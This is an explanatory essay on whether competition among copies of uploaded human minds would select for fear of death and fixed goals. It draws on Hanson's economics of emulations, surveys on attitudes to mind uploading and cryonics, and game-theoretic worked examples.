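# Whether uploaded copies of dead people would evolve to fear death and keep fixed goals

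## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

Mind uploading would copy a person's mind into a computer, most likely by scanning the brain in fine detail and running a model of it as software. Nobody has done it. Writers on the subject call the resulting program an upload, an emulation or an "em". Like any program, an upload could run in several places at once. Each running copy would have its own experiences from the moment it started and would gradually diverge from the others. All the copies descended from one person make up a lineage.

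Uploaded copies of dead people would need hardware and electricity, and somebody would have to pay for both. If there were many copies, they would probably compete for income and for machines to run on. Some people conclude that digital minds would then evolve by natural selection. In their view, copies that dreaded death would try harder to keep running, copies that wanted to multiply would do so, and copies that protected their goals from change would keep that fear and that desire. After enough rounds of copying, nearly all the remaining minds would have these traits.

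That sounds like a single story, but it has four parts, and they need different kinds of evidence:

1. The people who become uploads would be unusually afraid of death to begin with.
2. Competition among their copies would strengthen that fear.
3. Competition would also favour copies whose goals stay fixed, over copies whose goals drift through experience, ageing or deliberate editing.
4. The process would end in a stable equilibrium, which no new kind of copy could upset.

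Any of these could be true while the others are false. The people uploaded might fear death, and competition among their copies might then eliminate that fear. Copies might keep the fear but change everything else they care about. Or selection might favour both traits for a while without ever reaching a stable outcome, because which traits succeed depends on what everyone else is doing.

The parts of the claim come from different writers. The economist Robin Hanson worked through the economics of copied uploads in a 1994 article, *If Uploads Come First*, and Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, sketched a future in which some people upload and make many copies of themselves. The neuroscientist Randal Koene (2011), in *Embracing competitive developments*, comes nearest to the parts about fear and fixed goals. He starts from "Universal Darwinism", meaning competition and selection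 at every scale, and concludes that to last, a thinking entity most needs a survival-oriented and self-consistent system of reward. This differs slightly from the claim, which concerns fear of death rather than a drive to survive, and fixed goals rather than consistent ones. Koene also expects some thinking entities to learn to modify their own reward mechanisms in response to new information, which is in some tension with the idea that their goals would stay fixed.

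### How a dead person could become software

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes several methods of uploading a brain. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, cut it into layers, record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach themselves to neurons one at a time, learn to imitate them and then replace them. Nondestructive uploading would record the same detail while leaving the brain intact, but Chalmers sees no near-term technology that could do this in fine enough detail.

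Unlike gradual replacement, two other routes on Chalmers's list don't need a living patient, so they are the ones that matter here. The first is to preserve the brain shortly after death and upload it later. The familiar version is cryonics, which stores the brain at low temperature. Chalmers says nobody knows whether it preserves enough information. The company Nectome works on a variant that fixes the tissue chemically before cooling it. According to Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?*, this technique has preserved the fine structure of rabbit and pig brains, but it does not keep a brain working or restore its activity.

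The other route is to reconstruct the person from records, including brain scans and medical data, genetic material, recordings, the person's writings, and the testimony of people who knew them. Chalmers thinks that a superintelligent AI might be able to reconstruct much of a person from these. Turchin (2018), in *Digital Immortality*, calls this indirect uploading and proposes two standards for how close the copy must be to the original. On the strict standard, the copy may differ by no more than a person changes during one night's sleep, which he equates with behaving 99.9 per cent similarly. On the mild standard, the copy may lack the last year of experience, which he estimates could account for more than half of the person's memories.

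There is good reason to doubt that records could meet either standard. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the causal processes inside the system. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the diarist's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, because a diary contains far less information than is needed to determine the state of the brain that wrote it.

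This matters for the evolutionary claim because no diary covers being copied and then facing deletion while your duplicates carry on. A reconstruction's response to that situation would depend heavily on guesses by whoever did the reconstructing. If the diarist wrote a lot about the terror of dying, the reconstruction would talk like a terrified person, but it might not act like one.

The two routes would also produce uploads of different people. Brain preservation has to be arranged in advance and requires money or suitable insurance, and Chalmers observes that most people never arrange it. Those who do are plausibly more bothered by death than other people. Reconstruction requires good records and a later civilisation that takes an interest, but the dead person need not have wanted it. Chalmers doubts that our successors would bother to reconstruct all of the billions of past humans. His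 own plan is to write about AI and uploading so that somebody may want to reconstruct him. Fame and a large archive would greatly improve a person's chances of being reconstructed. However, Turchin urges living people to record themselves deliberately, and the wish to escape death would again be part of the motive for those who follow his advice.

### How far brain emulation has got

As of late 2026 nobody has uploaded a human being or come close. The largest brain map by number of neurons is a fruit fly's. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced in September a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons. They wrote that modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain "remains out of reach". In mice and humans, the largest volumes that researchers had reconstructed down to single synapses by 2025 measured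 about one cubic millimetre each, as Zanichelli and colleagues report. Simulating a brain from its map is a further step. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned a female fly's connectome into a network of 172,433 simple model neurons and put it, untrained, into a simulated body. It reached 95% of the odour sources in its arenas, while a version with shuffled connections reached 18%. But when the team tested 15 pathways whose role in the living fly biologists already know, only seven met the criteria it had set beforehand. A connectome records which neurons connect and by how many synapses, but not how the neurons behave or what modulates them. The startup Eon Systems has claimed a full emulation of a fly's brain in a virtual body, though according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain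 emulation of a fruit fly* it had not released the part that joins brain to body. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) reviewed a later crop of fly demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". Even the hopeful forecast in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* is that a human brain will run on a computer in the next few decades, not the next few years.

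### Natural selection without genes

Natural selection needs three conditions, none of which requires DNA: individuals differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents in the ways that differ (inheritance), and the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves (differences in reproduction). Wherever all three hold, it follows arithmetically that the types that leave more offspring take up a growing share of the population.

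Uploads would vary widely from the start because the people they were copied from differ. But computers copy files almost without error, so two new copies of the same person would be identical. They would come to differ through experience, for example if one spent a year drafting contracts while the other ran a failing business, or because someone edited one of them.

Uploads would inherit much more from their parents than animals do. A child gets half of each parent's genes and nothing of what the parents learned, while a new copy would get everything, including what its parent came to believe or want last week. But an operator could instead start every new copy from the same saved state, a snapshot of the upload at one moment. Anything the running copies had learned or come to want since then would not be passed on. Selection could still make some lineages more common than others, but changes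 would not accumulate within a lineage.

Which copies multiply fastest depends on who decides to make new ones. If copies pay for their own offspring out of their earnings, those with a strong desire to multiply would become more numerous. If employers or owners decide, the copies they want would become more numerous, which is closer to breeding sheepdogs than to evolution in the wild. Both are forms of selection, but they may favour different traits. Employers might avoid copying a worker that puts its own survival above its work, just as a breeder would avoid such a sheepdog.

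So easy copying can satisfy all three conditions, which means that some traits would evolve, but the conditions don't determine which ones. Fear of death would spread only if it increased the number of copies made of the uploads that have it.

This could happen quickly if copying is frequent. Suppose that one type of copy makes up 1% of the population, and that in each round of copying its members each leave 10% more copies than the others do. The ratio of that type to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, so the type makes up more than half of the population after 49 rounds. At one round a week, that takes less than a year, while 49 human generations take more than a thousand years.

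"Selection" can mean two things here. Entry selection is the filter that decides which people become uploads, and selection among copies is the difference in how fast lineages multiply afterwards. Entry selection acts once on each person, before any copying, and only sets the starting mix. It isn't natural selection in the sense just given, because passing through the filter doesn't result from leaving more offspring or cause anyone to leave more. In the example, a type that began at 1% still took over, so with steady competition and enough rounds, the starting mix wouldn't matter much provided that the winning type was present. Entry selection matters most if competition among copies is weak, or if the filter is so narrow that some kinds of people never get in.

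### Two things a copy might be afraid of

An animal has one body and dies with it. For an upload, "death" could mean two different events. One is the ending of a copy, when somebody stops and deletes one instance while others of its lineage, or a saved state, remain. The other is lineage extinction, the loss of every copy and every saved state of that person.

Suppose a firm starts a copy on Monday from a saved state, gives it a job and deletes it on Friday. The deletion erases five days of one copy's life. Under Turchin's strict standard, the saved state is a slightly different person from the copy that ends on Friday, because more than one night has passed, while under his mild standard it is the same person, who has lost a week. He proposed these standards for bringing back the dead, not for ending copies, but the question is much the same.

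Philosophers haven't settled how the copy ought to feel about being deleted on Friday. Chalmers discusses a man called Dave whose brain survives his uploading, leaving both a biological Dave and a digital Dave. One option is to treat this as fission: Dave survives as both, even if he is strictly identical to neither, and survival is what matters. A copy that took this view might regard its deletion as something like a forgotten week. Another might see itself as a separate conscious being that is about to die, and its duplicates as other people. Chalmers leans towards optimism about uploading but says he is unsure, and there is no reason to expect all uploads to agree.

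The two fears can lead to opposite behaviour. Someone who fears the extinction of their lineage has an excellent reason to make many copies and scatter them widely. Turchin remarks that copying beats any other survival strategy in the long run. Someone who fears the end of any copy has a reason to refuse short jobs that finish in deletion, and perhaps to make fewer copies. The claim that competition would favour fear of death could therefore hold for only one of these fears.

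### What "stable" means

The fourth part of the claim uses an idea from evolutionary game theory, the evolutionarily stable strategy. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in 1973 to explain why animals of the same species so often fight with restraint. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly all of a population follows it, selection cannot replace it with a rare alternative.

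To put it exactly, write E(A, B) for the payoff to an individual that plays A against one that plays B, with payoffs counted in offspring. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative T, one of two conditions holds:

- E(S, S) > E(T, S), or
- E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T).

While T is rare, almost every encounter is with an S, so T dies out if S does better against S than T does. The second condition applies when S and T do equally well against S. The outcome then depends on the rare encounters with T, and S has to do better against T than T does against itself. If they tie there too, selection favors neither, T can spread by chance, and S is not evolutionarily stable.

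In this example with invented numbers, two copies from different lineages claim the same block of hardware, and only one can run on it. Each either holds out or gives way. The hardware is worth 4 future copies to the lineage that gets it. If both hold out, they fight. Each wins half the time, and the loser's lineage ends up 2 copies worse off, so the average payoff is (4 − 2) / 2 = 1. If both give way, they toss a coin, and the average payoff is 2.

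| Payoff to this copy | The other holds out | The other gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Holds out | 1 | 4 |
| Gives way | 0 | 2 |

Holding out is evolutionarily stable here, because a rare copy that gives way in a population of holdouts gets 0 where the others get 1. Giving way is not stable, because a rare holdout in a population that gives way gets 4 where the others get 2. Stability doesn't make the population better off, since everyone averages 1 when all hold out and would average 2 if all gave way.

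If fighting is more damaging, so that the loser's lineage drops 6 copies instead of 2, two holdouts average −1, and a copy that gives way does better among holdouts with its 0. A rare holdout still does well among copies that give way, so neither strategy is stable, and the population moves towards a mixture in which two thirds of the copies hold out and one third give way. Anyone who wants to show that fear of death would take over completely has to show that the losses from fighting resemble the first case and not the second.

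The definition is also narrower than the everyday sense of "equilibrium". It concerns whether a population would stay in a given state, not whether it would ever reach it. The answer always depends on which alternative strategies are considered. Mutation gives animals new strategies a little at a time, whereas an engineer who can edit uploads could introduce one that nobody has tried before.

### What the argument takes for granted

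Every version of the claim assumes that uploads work, that they act like the people they came from, and that copying them is cheap. The fly research shows how far these assumptions are from being testable. For the sake of argument, we can suppose that all three are true.

The claim depends on the assumption about behaviour more than it appears to. If an upload reasons like the original but has lost some of the original's emotions, a fearful person's upload might not be fearful, and we can infer little about the copies from the people who pass the entry filter. This could happen because fear in humans involves hormones and other chemical signals as well as wiring, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that current brain models largely omit neuromodulation.

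Duplicating an upload's file might cost next to nothing while the machine that runs it stays expensive. This gap would create the competition, because copies would have little left to compete for if running them were free as well.

The argument does not require uploads to be conscious. Chalmers divides philosophers into those who think consciousness is essentially biological and those who think the right causal organisation is enough, and he favours the second view. Selection would work the same way under either view, because if a program felt nothing but acted to avoid deletion exactly as a frightened person would, it would leave just as many copies. It also does not matter whether the upload really is the person who died. Selection acts on how copies behave, how faithfully new copies inherit that behaviour, and who pays for the hardware.

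## Survey evidence on who would be uploaded

Uploading promises a way to avoid death, so the people who most want it should be those who most mind dying. Hanson says in a footnote to his 1994 article that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, most of whom went to some trouble for a chance at being revived. Roger Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, an essay on the ethics of uploads, argues that people who expected to become slaves or second-class citizens would refuse to upload, "perhaps short of this being the only way to cheat death". If the first uploads are offered bad terms, then, only people desperate to avoid death will accept them.

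Hanson thinks cryonics patients might be uploaded first if it is easier to get legal permission to dissect and experiment on their brains. In his account, fear plays a role only in the patients' earlier decision to be frozen. It therefore matters a lot whether people who want cryonics or similar procedures are more afraid of death than other people. Psychologists have collected only a little data on this.

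### Who approves of mind uploading

Most of the research comes from Michael Laakasuo of the University of Helsinki and his co-authors. In the first set of studies, *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018), 952 people read a short story about a scientist who uploads himself. In the basic version he uses the gradual method, neuron by neuron, and at the end his body drops to the floor and he wakes up inside the computer. The participants then rated his conduct on statements such as that he had acted morally or that he should be punished.

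Only one of the four studies measured fear of death. In it, 221 visitors to a Finnish public library completed a seven-item death anxiety scale, which the researchers had shortened from a standard fifteen items. With age, gender, interest in science fiction and attitudes to suicide held constant, each extra point of anxiety on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.15 points more approval of uploading, also on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.29). On that estimate, a person with the highest possible anxiety score would approve 0.9 points more than a person with the lowest. Interest in science fiction had a coefficient of 0.26 in the same model.

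This is weak evidence. When the team also controlled for moral concerns about purity and for how easily sexual matters disgusted people, the coefficient for death anxiety fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. The drop was small, but the result was already borderline, and the team left death anxiety out of its follow-up study of 303 students. An earlier study of 160 people in the same library included a personality test with a scale for general proneness to fear and anxiety. Neither that scale nor any other personality trait in the test predicted approval.

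The scales also have problems. One of the death anxiety items is "I fear dying a painful death", and being uploaded after you die does nothing to make dying less painful. The suicide scale has a more serious problem, because Laakasuo and colleagues may have read its results backwards. They report that people who condemn suicide were more likely to approve of uploading, and infer that people see uploading as a way of extending life and not as a way of dying. But all four items on the scale are favourable to suicide, and according to the paper's description of its methods, high scores mean more acceptance. If that description is right, people who accept suicide approve more of uploading, and the inference loses its support.

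A later survey, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), used a much larger sample but a less direct measure. Its 1,007 English-speaking participants were given a similar story online. Average approval of uploading was 4.58 out of 7 among people who think nothing follows death, 4.21 among the unsure and 3.91 among believers in some kind of afterlife. People who felt their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things approved slightly less (correlation −0.19). The researchers conclude that people with less reason to worry about dying are more likely to condemn uploading.

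That conclusion relies on certain beliefs as a proxy for fear of death, but an atheist who expects nothing after death may be calm about it. The 2023 paper reports no measure of death anxiety, and it cites a review that found a weak or nonexistent link between religion and death anxiety.

Other traits predict approval too. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) used answers from the same round of data collection and found that people high in Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends, looked more favourably on uploading. Psychopathy did not predict approval. They worry that people with antisocial personalities might take up the technology disproportionately. If approval predicts who would sign up, we should expect a surplus of people high in Machiavellianism and science fiction fans, as well as any surplus of fearful people.

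These results may not tell us who would be uploaded, however, because the studies all measured moral approval of a fictional scientist, and none of the results above concerns whether participants wanted to be uploaded themselves. People can morally approve of a choice without wanting to make it, as many do with becoming a monk.

### Who signs up for cryonics

Cryonics is a better guide, because people can already buy it. *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021) surveyed 1,487 Americans. Three quarters had heard of the idea, 20% expressed interest in signing up and 6% said they had decided to be preserved. *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 249 adults in Switzerland and found a very similar level of interest, with 20.1% actively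 interested or intending to sign up. Both teams have ties to the field. The American survey came from the European Biostasis Foundation, and staff of Tomorrow Biostasis, a company that sells the service, co-wrote the Swiss one.

Other surveys have produced very different numbers. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* cites a 2014 German survey in which as many as 22% could imagine having their brains preserved. It also cites informal surveys from 2012 in which only 1% of people wanted to live beyond their biological lifespan. As the article says, the results probably depend a lot on how the question is asked.

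In the American data, attitudes to death correlated with attitudes to cryonics, but the people who stood out as interested in cryonics were those who wanted a longer life or wanted to see the future. The Swiss researchers likewise found that a preference for life extension and earlier exposure to the idea mattered more than demographics. Wanting more life is different from dreading death. Benjamin Franklin, whom the Brain Preservation Foundation quotes, seems curious and not especially frightened when he writes in 1773 that he would like to be preserved in a cask of Madeira with a few friends, because he longed to see what America would be like in a hundred years.

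Few people who express interest in being preserved act on it. Cryonics organisations have preserved several hundred people worldwide and signed up a few thousand more, whereas 6% of American adults would be over 15 million people. Cost, effort, doubt and embarrassment stop nearly everyone, and those who do sign up may differ from those who only express interest in a survey. Finding out how they differ would require comparing people who have contracts with people who don't, using a proper measure of death anxiety. A survey of the general public can't do this because it would reach almost nobody with a contract.

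Even a weak link between fear of death and willingness to be uploaded would have some effect if selection were very strict. Suppose the correlation is 0.15, which is an invented figure but about as strong as the links in these studies, and that both traits follow a bell curve. If only the most willing 1% sign up, their average fear will be 0.4 standard deviations above the population's, and the typical entrant will be more afraid than about two thirds of people. If only the most willing person in a million signs up, the typical entrant will be more afraid than about 77% of people. Even that would not make the typical entrant unusually afraid, and many entrants would be calmer than average.

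Selection could also weaken. Today's respondents are reacting to uploading, which doesn't exist, or to cryonics, which may never work. Once uploading was reliable, cheap and legal, and people regularly talked to uploaded friends and neighbours, it would no longer take an unusual personality to want it. If half of the population signed up, the same correlation of 0.15 would put the average entrant only about 0.12 standard deviations above the population average. We can't predict from attitude surveys which of these situations to expect, because that depends on future prices, laws and other people's experiences, which respondents know nothing about.

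### Whether the upload would be the same person

Someone who is terrified of death but thinks an upload would be a different person has no selfish reason to sign up. They would expect to die while a stranger with their memories carried on. So people who choose uploading for their own sake are also selected by their beliefs about personal identity.

The stories in the Helsinki studies largely bypass this filter, because they describe the scientist waking up inside the computer. The best evidence on the filter comes from the PhilPapers surveys, in which Chalmers and the philosopher David Bourget asked professional philosophers for their views on standard problems. One problem was whether you would survive a teletransporter, a machine that scans and destroys your body and builds an exact replica elsewhere from new matter. In 2009, 36% accepted or leaned towards survival, 31% accepted or leaned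 towards death, and the rest gave some other answer. The 2020 survey added a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. About 27% said that the person survives and 54% said that the person dies.

Philosophers are not typical of the public, and they weren't saying what they would do on their deathbeds. But if most ordinary people came to share their view, the second filter could remove more people than the first, including many of the most fearful.

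How strictly this filter works depends on when the uploading happens. A healthy person who volunteers for destructive uploading will die if they are wrong about identity, so a strong fear of death is a reason to stay away. Someone who arranges to have their brain preserved after death risks only money if they are wrong. A frightened person might decide that the fee is worth paying even if they think uploading has only a small chance of preserving them. Fear of death should therefore predict enrolment better among people who arrange preservation after death than among living volunteers for a destructive scan.

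The second filter would also affect what kind of fear the uploads have. People who sign up for their own sake mostly believe that they can continue as a pattern of information on new hardware. They are more likely than most to be untroubled by the deletion of one copy when a recent saved state exists, and to be horrified at losing every copy and every saved state. The belief doesn't guarantee that attitude, because a person can think they would survive a move to a computer but not in a duplicate. The 2023 survey didn't test this distinction, because Laakasuo and colleagues deliberately had the scientist's body die so that participants wouldn't think of two copies of the same mind.

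### Whether the fear would survive the move

If many people who fear death signed up for uploading, they might still fear it afterwards. In *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, Linssen and Lemmens (2016) assume that emulation works and preserves the person, and argue that death anxiety would change form but not go away.

They first concede that an upload wouldn't age or die in a car crash, and that a well-designed system would move it to another machine if its hardware failed. With backups, death would become a matter of degree, because an upload restored from last month's backup would lose a month. Uploads would also have fewer daily reminders of mortality, such as illness and funerals. Having other copies might comfort an upload the way having children comforts some people.

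Linssen and Lemmens object that the risk never reaches zero, and they doubt that fear shrinks in proportion to it. They quote the anthropologist Ernest Becker, who thought that losing 900 years of life to an accident is more threatening than losing 90. People also get used to any level of safety and then want more. Uploads would face new dangers too. Anyone with access to the hardware could erase, alter or secretly copy them, and they might have no control over the machine they run on. An upload might therefore worry about data security as people now worry about their hearts.

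The other source of fear in their account is the body. An upload would still need one, whether a robot or a simulated figure, and they think much of the present fear of death comes from being confined to a body we can't change. Uploads could have far more choice of body, but any body has limits. An upload would run into those limits every day, so it could think about them much more than about rare hardware failures.

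The paper's argument is conceptual, with considerations on both sides and no measurements to show which are stronger. The closest thing to an experiment in the paper is a second-hand account of a virtual reality study. The researchers told participants that a university would store digital likenesses of them for future generations. When the participants learned that this wasn't true, they became so angry that the researchers abandoned the study. This suggests that people can care a great deal about a digital legacy, but a stored likeness is very different from a running mind.

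Neither source of fear has much to do with the ending of a single copy. Frustration with a body's limits is a separate matter from the ending of a copy or a lineage. For Linssen and Lemmens, an upload dies only when its simulation ends irreversibly, for example because the data are lost, which is closer to lineage extinction. They also expect attitudes among uploads to vary greatly. A person's score on a death anxiety scale before uploading would therefore be a poor guide to how their copies felt about being switched off. Such a score mixes dread of pain and bodily decline with dread of not existing.

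### When somebody else chooses

So far we have assumed that people choose uploading for themselves. But scanning a brain and running the copy would be expensive, and whoever paid would have a say in who was uploaded.

Hanson expects investors to lend the money and take repayment out of the upload's wages. They would look for capable people with what he calls extreme and pliable values, because such people would be the most likely to repay. An investor might like a candidate who would rather live in poverty than not live at all, but a candidate with no qualification beyond a terror of dying probably wouldn't earn enough to repay the loan.

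If researchers chose whom to upload, they would probably screen candidates. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, propose a procedure modelled partly on how NASA picked its first astronauts. Candidates would be volunteers aged about 21 to 65. The panel would turn away people with brain injuries, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violent crime, as well as members of the research team and their close relatives. It would favour people who are friendly, compassionate and consistently satisfied with their lives. The finalists would live together under observation for as long as the project could afford. Feygin and colleagues would like the first person uploaded to be experienced in AI research, and ideally a whole team of AI safety researchers would be uploaded at the same time.

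This procedure would select both for and against fear of death. Feygin and colleagues name only one benefit to the volunteer, a form of immortality, so applicants would probably tend to be people who care about not dying. They also want to make the questionnaires somewhat long and tedious to put off the half-hearted, which would leave the most strongly motivated. But the panel would then choose the contented and sociable applicants, and severe anxiety about death would presumably count against a candidate.

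A relative may be the one who decides to have a dead person uploaded. The Brain Preservation Foundation observes that some people who don't want preservation for themselves still see the point of it for a child or young adult who dies of disease or in an accident, for the sake of those left behind. The decision then reflects the parents' grief and isn't evidence of the child's attitude to death. The same is true when a family or company rebuilds someone from records. Dearnaley's essay allows for such uploads, perhaps made by training a model on humans in general and then fine-tuning it on data about one person. A widow would want her husband back whether or not he had been afraid to die, and a company would pick people whom customers would pay to talk to. The argument that the filter selects for fear therefore doesn't apply to these uploads.

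### Why the first few dozen could matter most

Biases in who gets uploaded matter little if people of every kind are uploaded. But Hanson suggests that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs, which could leave some kinds of people out.

This would happen if making an upload from a brain cost far more than copying an existing upload, or if hardware were so cheap that even the earliest uploads ran very fast. In the first case, an employer who needed another lawyer would copy one who was already running instead of paying for a new scan. In the second, early uploads could gain years of experience while the rest of the world lived through months, and latecomers would find it hard to catch up. In both cases the early uploads would also be a proven product. They would soon enter professions that had no trained uploads, because a copy could borrow money and learn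 the trade. Hanson does expect limits, since large families of near-identical copies might do badly at creative work and a labour market takes time to absorb new workers.

With so few founders, chance matters. Suppose that one in five available candidates is intensely afraid of death, and that copies of just five people end up doing most of the work. If the five are picked without regard to fear, the probability that none of them is intensely afraid is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the entry filter doubles the share of intensely fearful candidates to two in five, that probability falls to about 8%. A modest bias in the filter could therefore determine whether any of the minds doing most of the world's work have an intense fear of death. If none did, competition could favour that fear only after experience or editing had produced it in some of the copies.

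If scanning became cheap early on, new people could keep being uploaded and the founders' traits would matter less. But Hanson argues that delaying uploading would increase the founders' advantage, because computers would keep improving in the meantime, making copies cheaper and faster from the first day. On this view, the later uploading arrives, the more the world's workforce would depend on who happened to be scanned first.

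## Economic reasoning on whether copies would fear death

Suppose that some of the first few dozen uploads dread death and others hardly think about it. Which group ends up with most of the copies depends on what each costs to employ and how quickly each can afford to multiply. Hanson worked through this in his 1994 article and reached two conclusions about death. One seems to support the claim that competition favours fear of death, but the other contradicts that claim.

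### How copying lowers wages

Hanson gives the example of an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her possessions, spouse and job, so the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which depends mainly on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. She might agree even if the copy began life in debt for its own hardware, provided that lawyers earned enough to repay the debt and still live tolerably.

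She will therefore keep agreeing to new copies as long as lawyers earn more than her minimum acceptable income. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes their wages down. This process would continue even if most uploads rejected her way of thinking. It takes only a few who accept it, provided they are too numerous to conspire to keep wages high.

Three uploaded lawyers might agree to be copied for wages of at least 90, 50 and 20 a day, respectively. All three multiply while the wage is above 90. The first stops when it falls below 90, and the second when it falls below 50. The third continues until the wage is close to 20. By then there are more lawyers than ever, nearly all of them are copies of the third, and the other two lineages have lost their jobs. In a footnote, Hanson adds that he means wages for a given amount of work, not time. A fast worker could therefore undercut a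 slow one without living any worse.

Hanson later told Gizmodo that the wage would settle at the cost of renting and running the hardware for one copy, plus a share of the cost of training, plus whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for that type of job. The share of training could be tiny. If training a lawyer costs as much as a million days of hardware, and the lineage runs a million copies, each copy has to earn only one day's hardware cost to cover the training. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available.

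### Loving life without minding its end

In the 1994 article, wages could stop falling because no capable upload thinks a copy worth making for such low pay. They could also stop because copies reach the subsistence wage, the income that just covers what they need to run, and any further cut would make them too unproductive to earn even that. Hanson thinks few of today's potential uploads would work for subsistence wages, but those few could supply most of the population. He expects them to be people who "value life even when life is hard". This, his first conclusion about death, seems to support the idea that competition produces a fear of dying.

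Hanson's second conclusion is that, because uploads can buy reproduction directly, selection over many rounds of copying should favour the values that earn a lineage the highest long-term return on its investments, whether in new copies, new skills or leisure. He expects lineages that are reluctant to copy to fall behind, and those that copy wildly because they like having lots of copies to become numerous for a while, then run short of wealth and lose out.

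Hanson considers a copy that might make a lot of money but will more likely run out of funds and be evicted from its brain and body. Many people would refuse to make such a copy because they hate the thought of that "death". Others would see it as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party, because they would lose only their experiences after the last copying. Hanson expects evolution to favor the second attitude. If he is right, competition would weaken the fear of a copy's ending.

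The two conclusions are compatible because loving life and dreading its end affect different decisions. Someone who loves life will think a hard or short life is better than none, which makes them cheap to employ, while dreading the end makes them more expensive to employ.

Suppose hardware costs 10 a day and two lineages of copies will both work for that wage. Copies in the first lineage don't mind being deleted, while those in the second accept deletion only if the employer pays 30 to their surviving relatives. For a 300-day job, the fearful copy costs 3,030 and the calm one 3,000, a difference of 1%. For a one-day job, the fearful copy costs 40 and the calm one 10. Because the payment to relatives is the same however long the job lasts, fearful lineages would lose the short jobs first. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work, often on tasks that take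 them about an hour.

### What happens to a lineage that takes risks

An example with invented numbers illustrates the eviction case. Each venture needs some capital and a new copy to run it. The venture has a 30% chance of returning 5 times its capital. Otherwise it returns nothing, and the copy ends because it can't pay for its hardware.

One lineage refuses all such ventures, and its wealth stays at 1. Another stakes 20% of its wealth every round, spread over many independent ventures. It keeps 0.8 and gets back about 0.2 × 5 × 0.3 = 0.3, so its wealth multiplies by about 1.10 each round and by about 117 over 50 rounds. If the two lineages started equally rich, the one that refused then holds less than 1% of their combined wealth. Luck hardly affects this result. With 1,000 ventures a round, usually between 270 and 330 succeed, so wealth multiplies by between 1.07 and 1.13. The lineage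 that takes the risks far outgrows the other, even though about 700 of its copies end in every round.

If all the ventures in a round succeed or fail together, average growth is still 1.10 times per round, but the lineage's wealth is multiplied by 1.8 in a good round and by 0.8 in a bad one. In a typical run, 15 of the 50 rounds are good, so the lineage ends up with 1.8¹⁵ × 0.8³⁵, or about 2.7 times what it started with. If it staked 50% instead, it would triple its wealth in each good round and halve it in each bad one, and in a typical run it would lose more than 99.9% of its wealth.

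| Share staked each round | Wealth after 50 rounds, independent ventures | Typical wealth after 50 rounds, shared fate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 117 | 2.7 |
| 50% | about 70,000 | 0.0004 |
| 100% | about 640 million | 0 |

The boldest lineage does best when ventures succeed or fail independently. But when they all succeed or fail together, the best stake is 12.5% of the lineage, and staking more than about 27% typically shrinks it. A lineage that stakes everything in this case has only a 0.2% chance of surviving five rounds.

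This fits a footnote in which Hanson says that evolution should favour values roughly logarithmic in the returns over short, independent periods. Wealth multiplies from round to round, so typical growth depends on the average logarithm of each round's growth. A total loss in any round has a logarithm of minus infinity, so no later success can make up for it.

Selection therefore works against fear of ending a single copy and favours caution about losing the whole lineage. Copies of one person are especially exposed to shared failures because they have the same blind spots and may all make the same bad investment at once. They might also run in the same data centre. A lineage that lasted would probably keep its saved states in several places and hold some wealth in reserve. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson likewise says uploads need not fear death but would fear the destruction that war brings.

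Competition would quickly remove reckless lineages but might take a long time to separate careful ones from very careful ones. A lineage that stakes 20% of what it has when 12.5% would be better still grows, only more slowly, whereas one that stakes everything soon disappears. A lineage could also be cautious without its members feeling fear, by following a rule about reserves and backups.

### Shulman's case for copies that accept deletion

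Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that copies' willingness to stop running would be economically useful even when no gamble is involved. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related copies, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. He thinks such groups would produce much more with the same hardware than copies who each wanted to keep running.

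Shulman starts from the fact that people work much better at some times than at others. They get tired, bored and distracted, and they do nothing while asleep. An operator could save an upload's state regularly and find the moment at which it worked best. For each short task, the operator would start a copy from that state and delete it when the task was done. For longer jobs, a copy would first learn the material, and the operator would then save its new state and use copies of it for the subtasks. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

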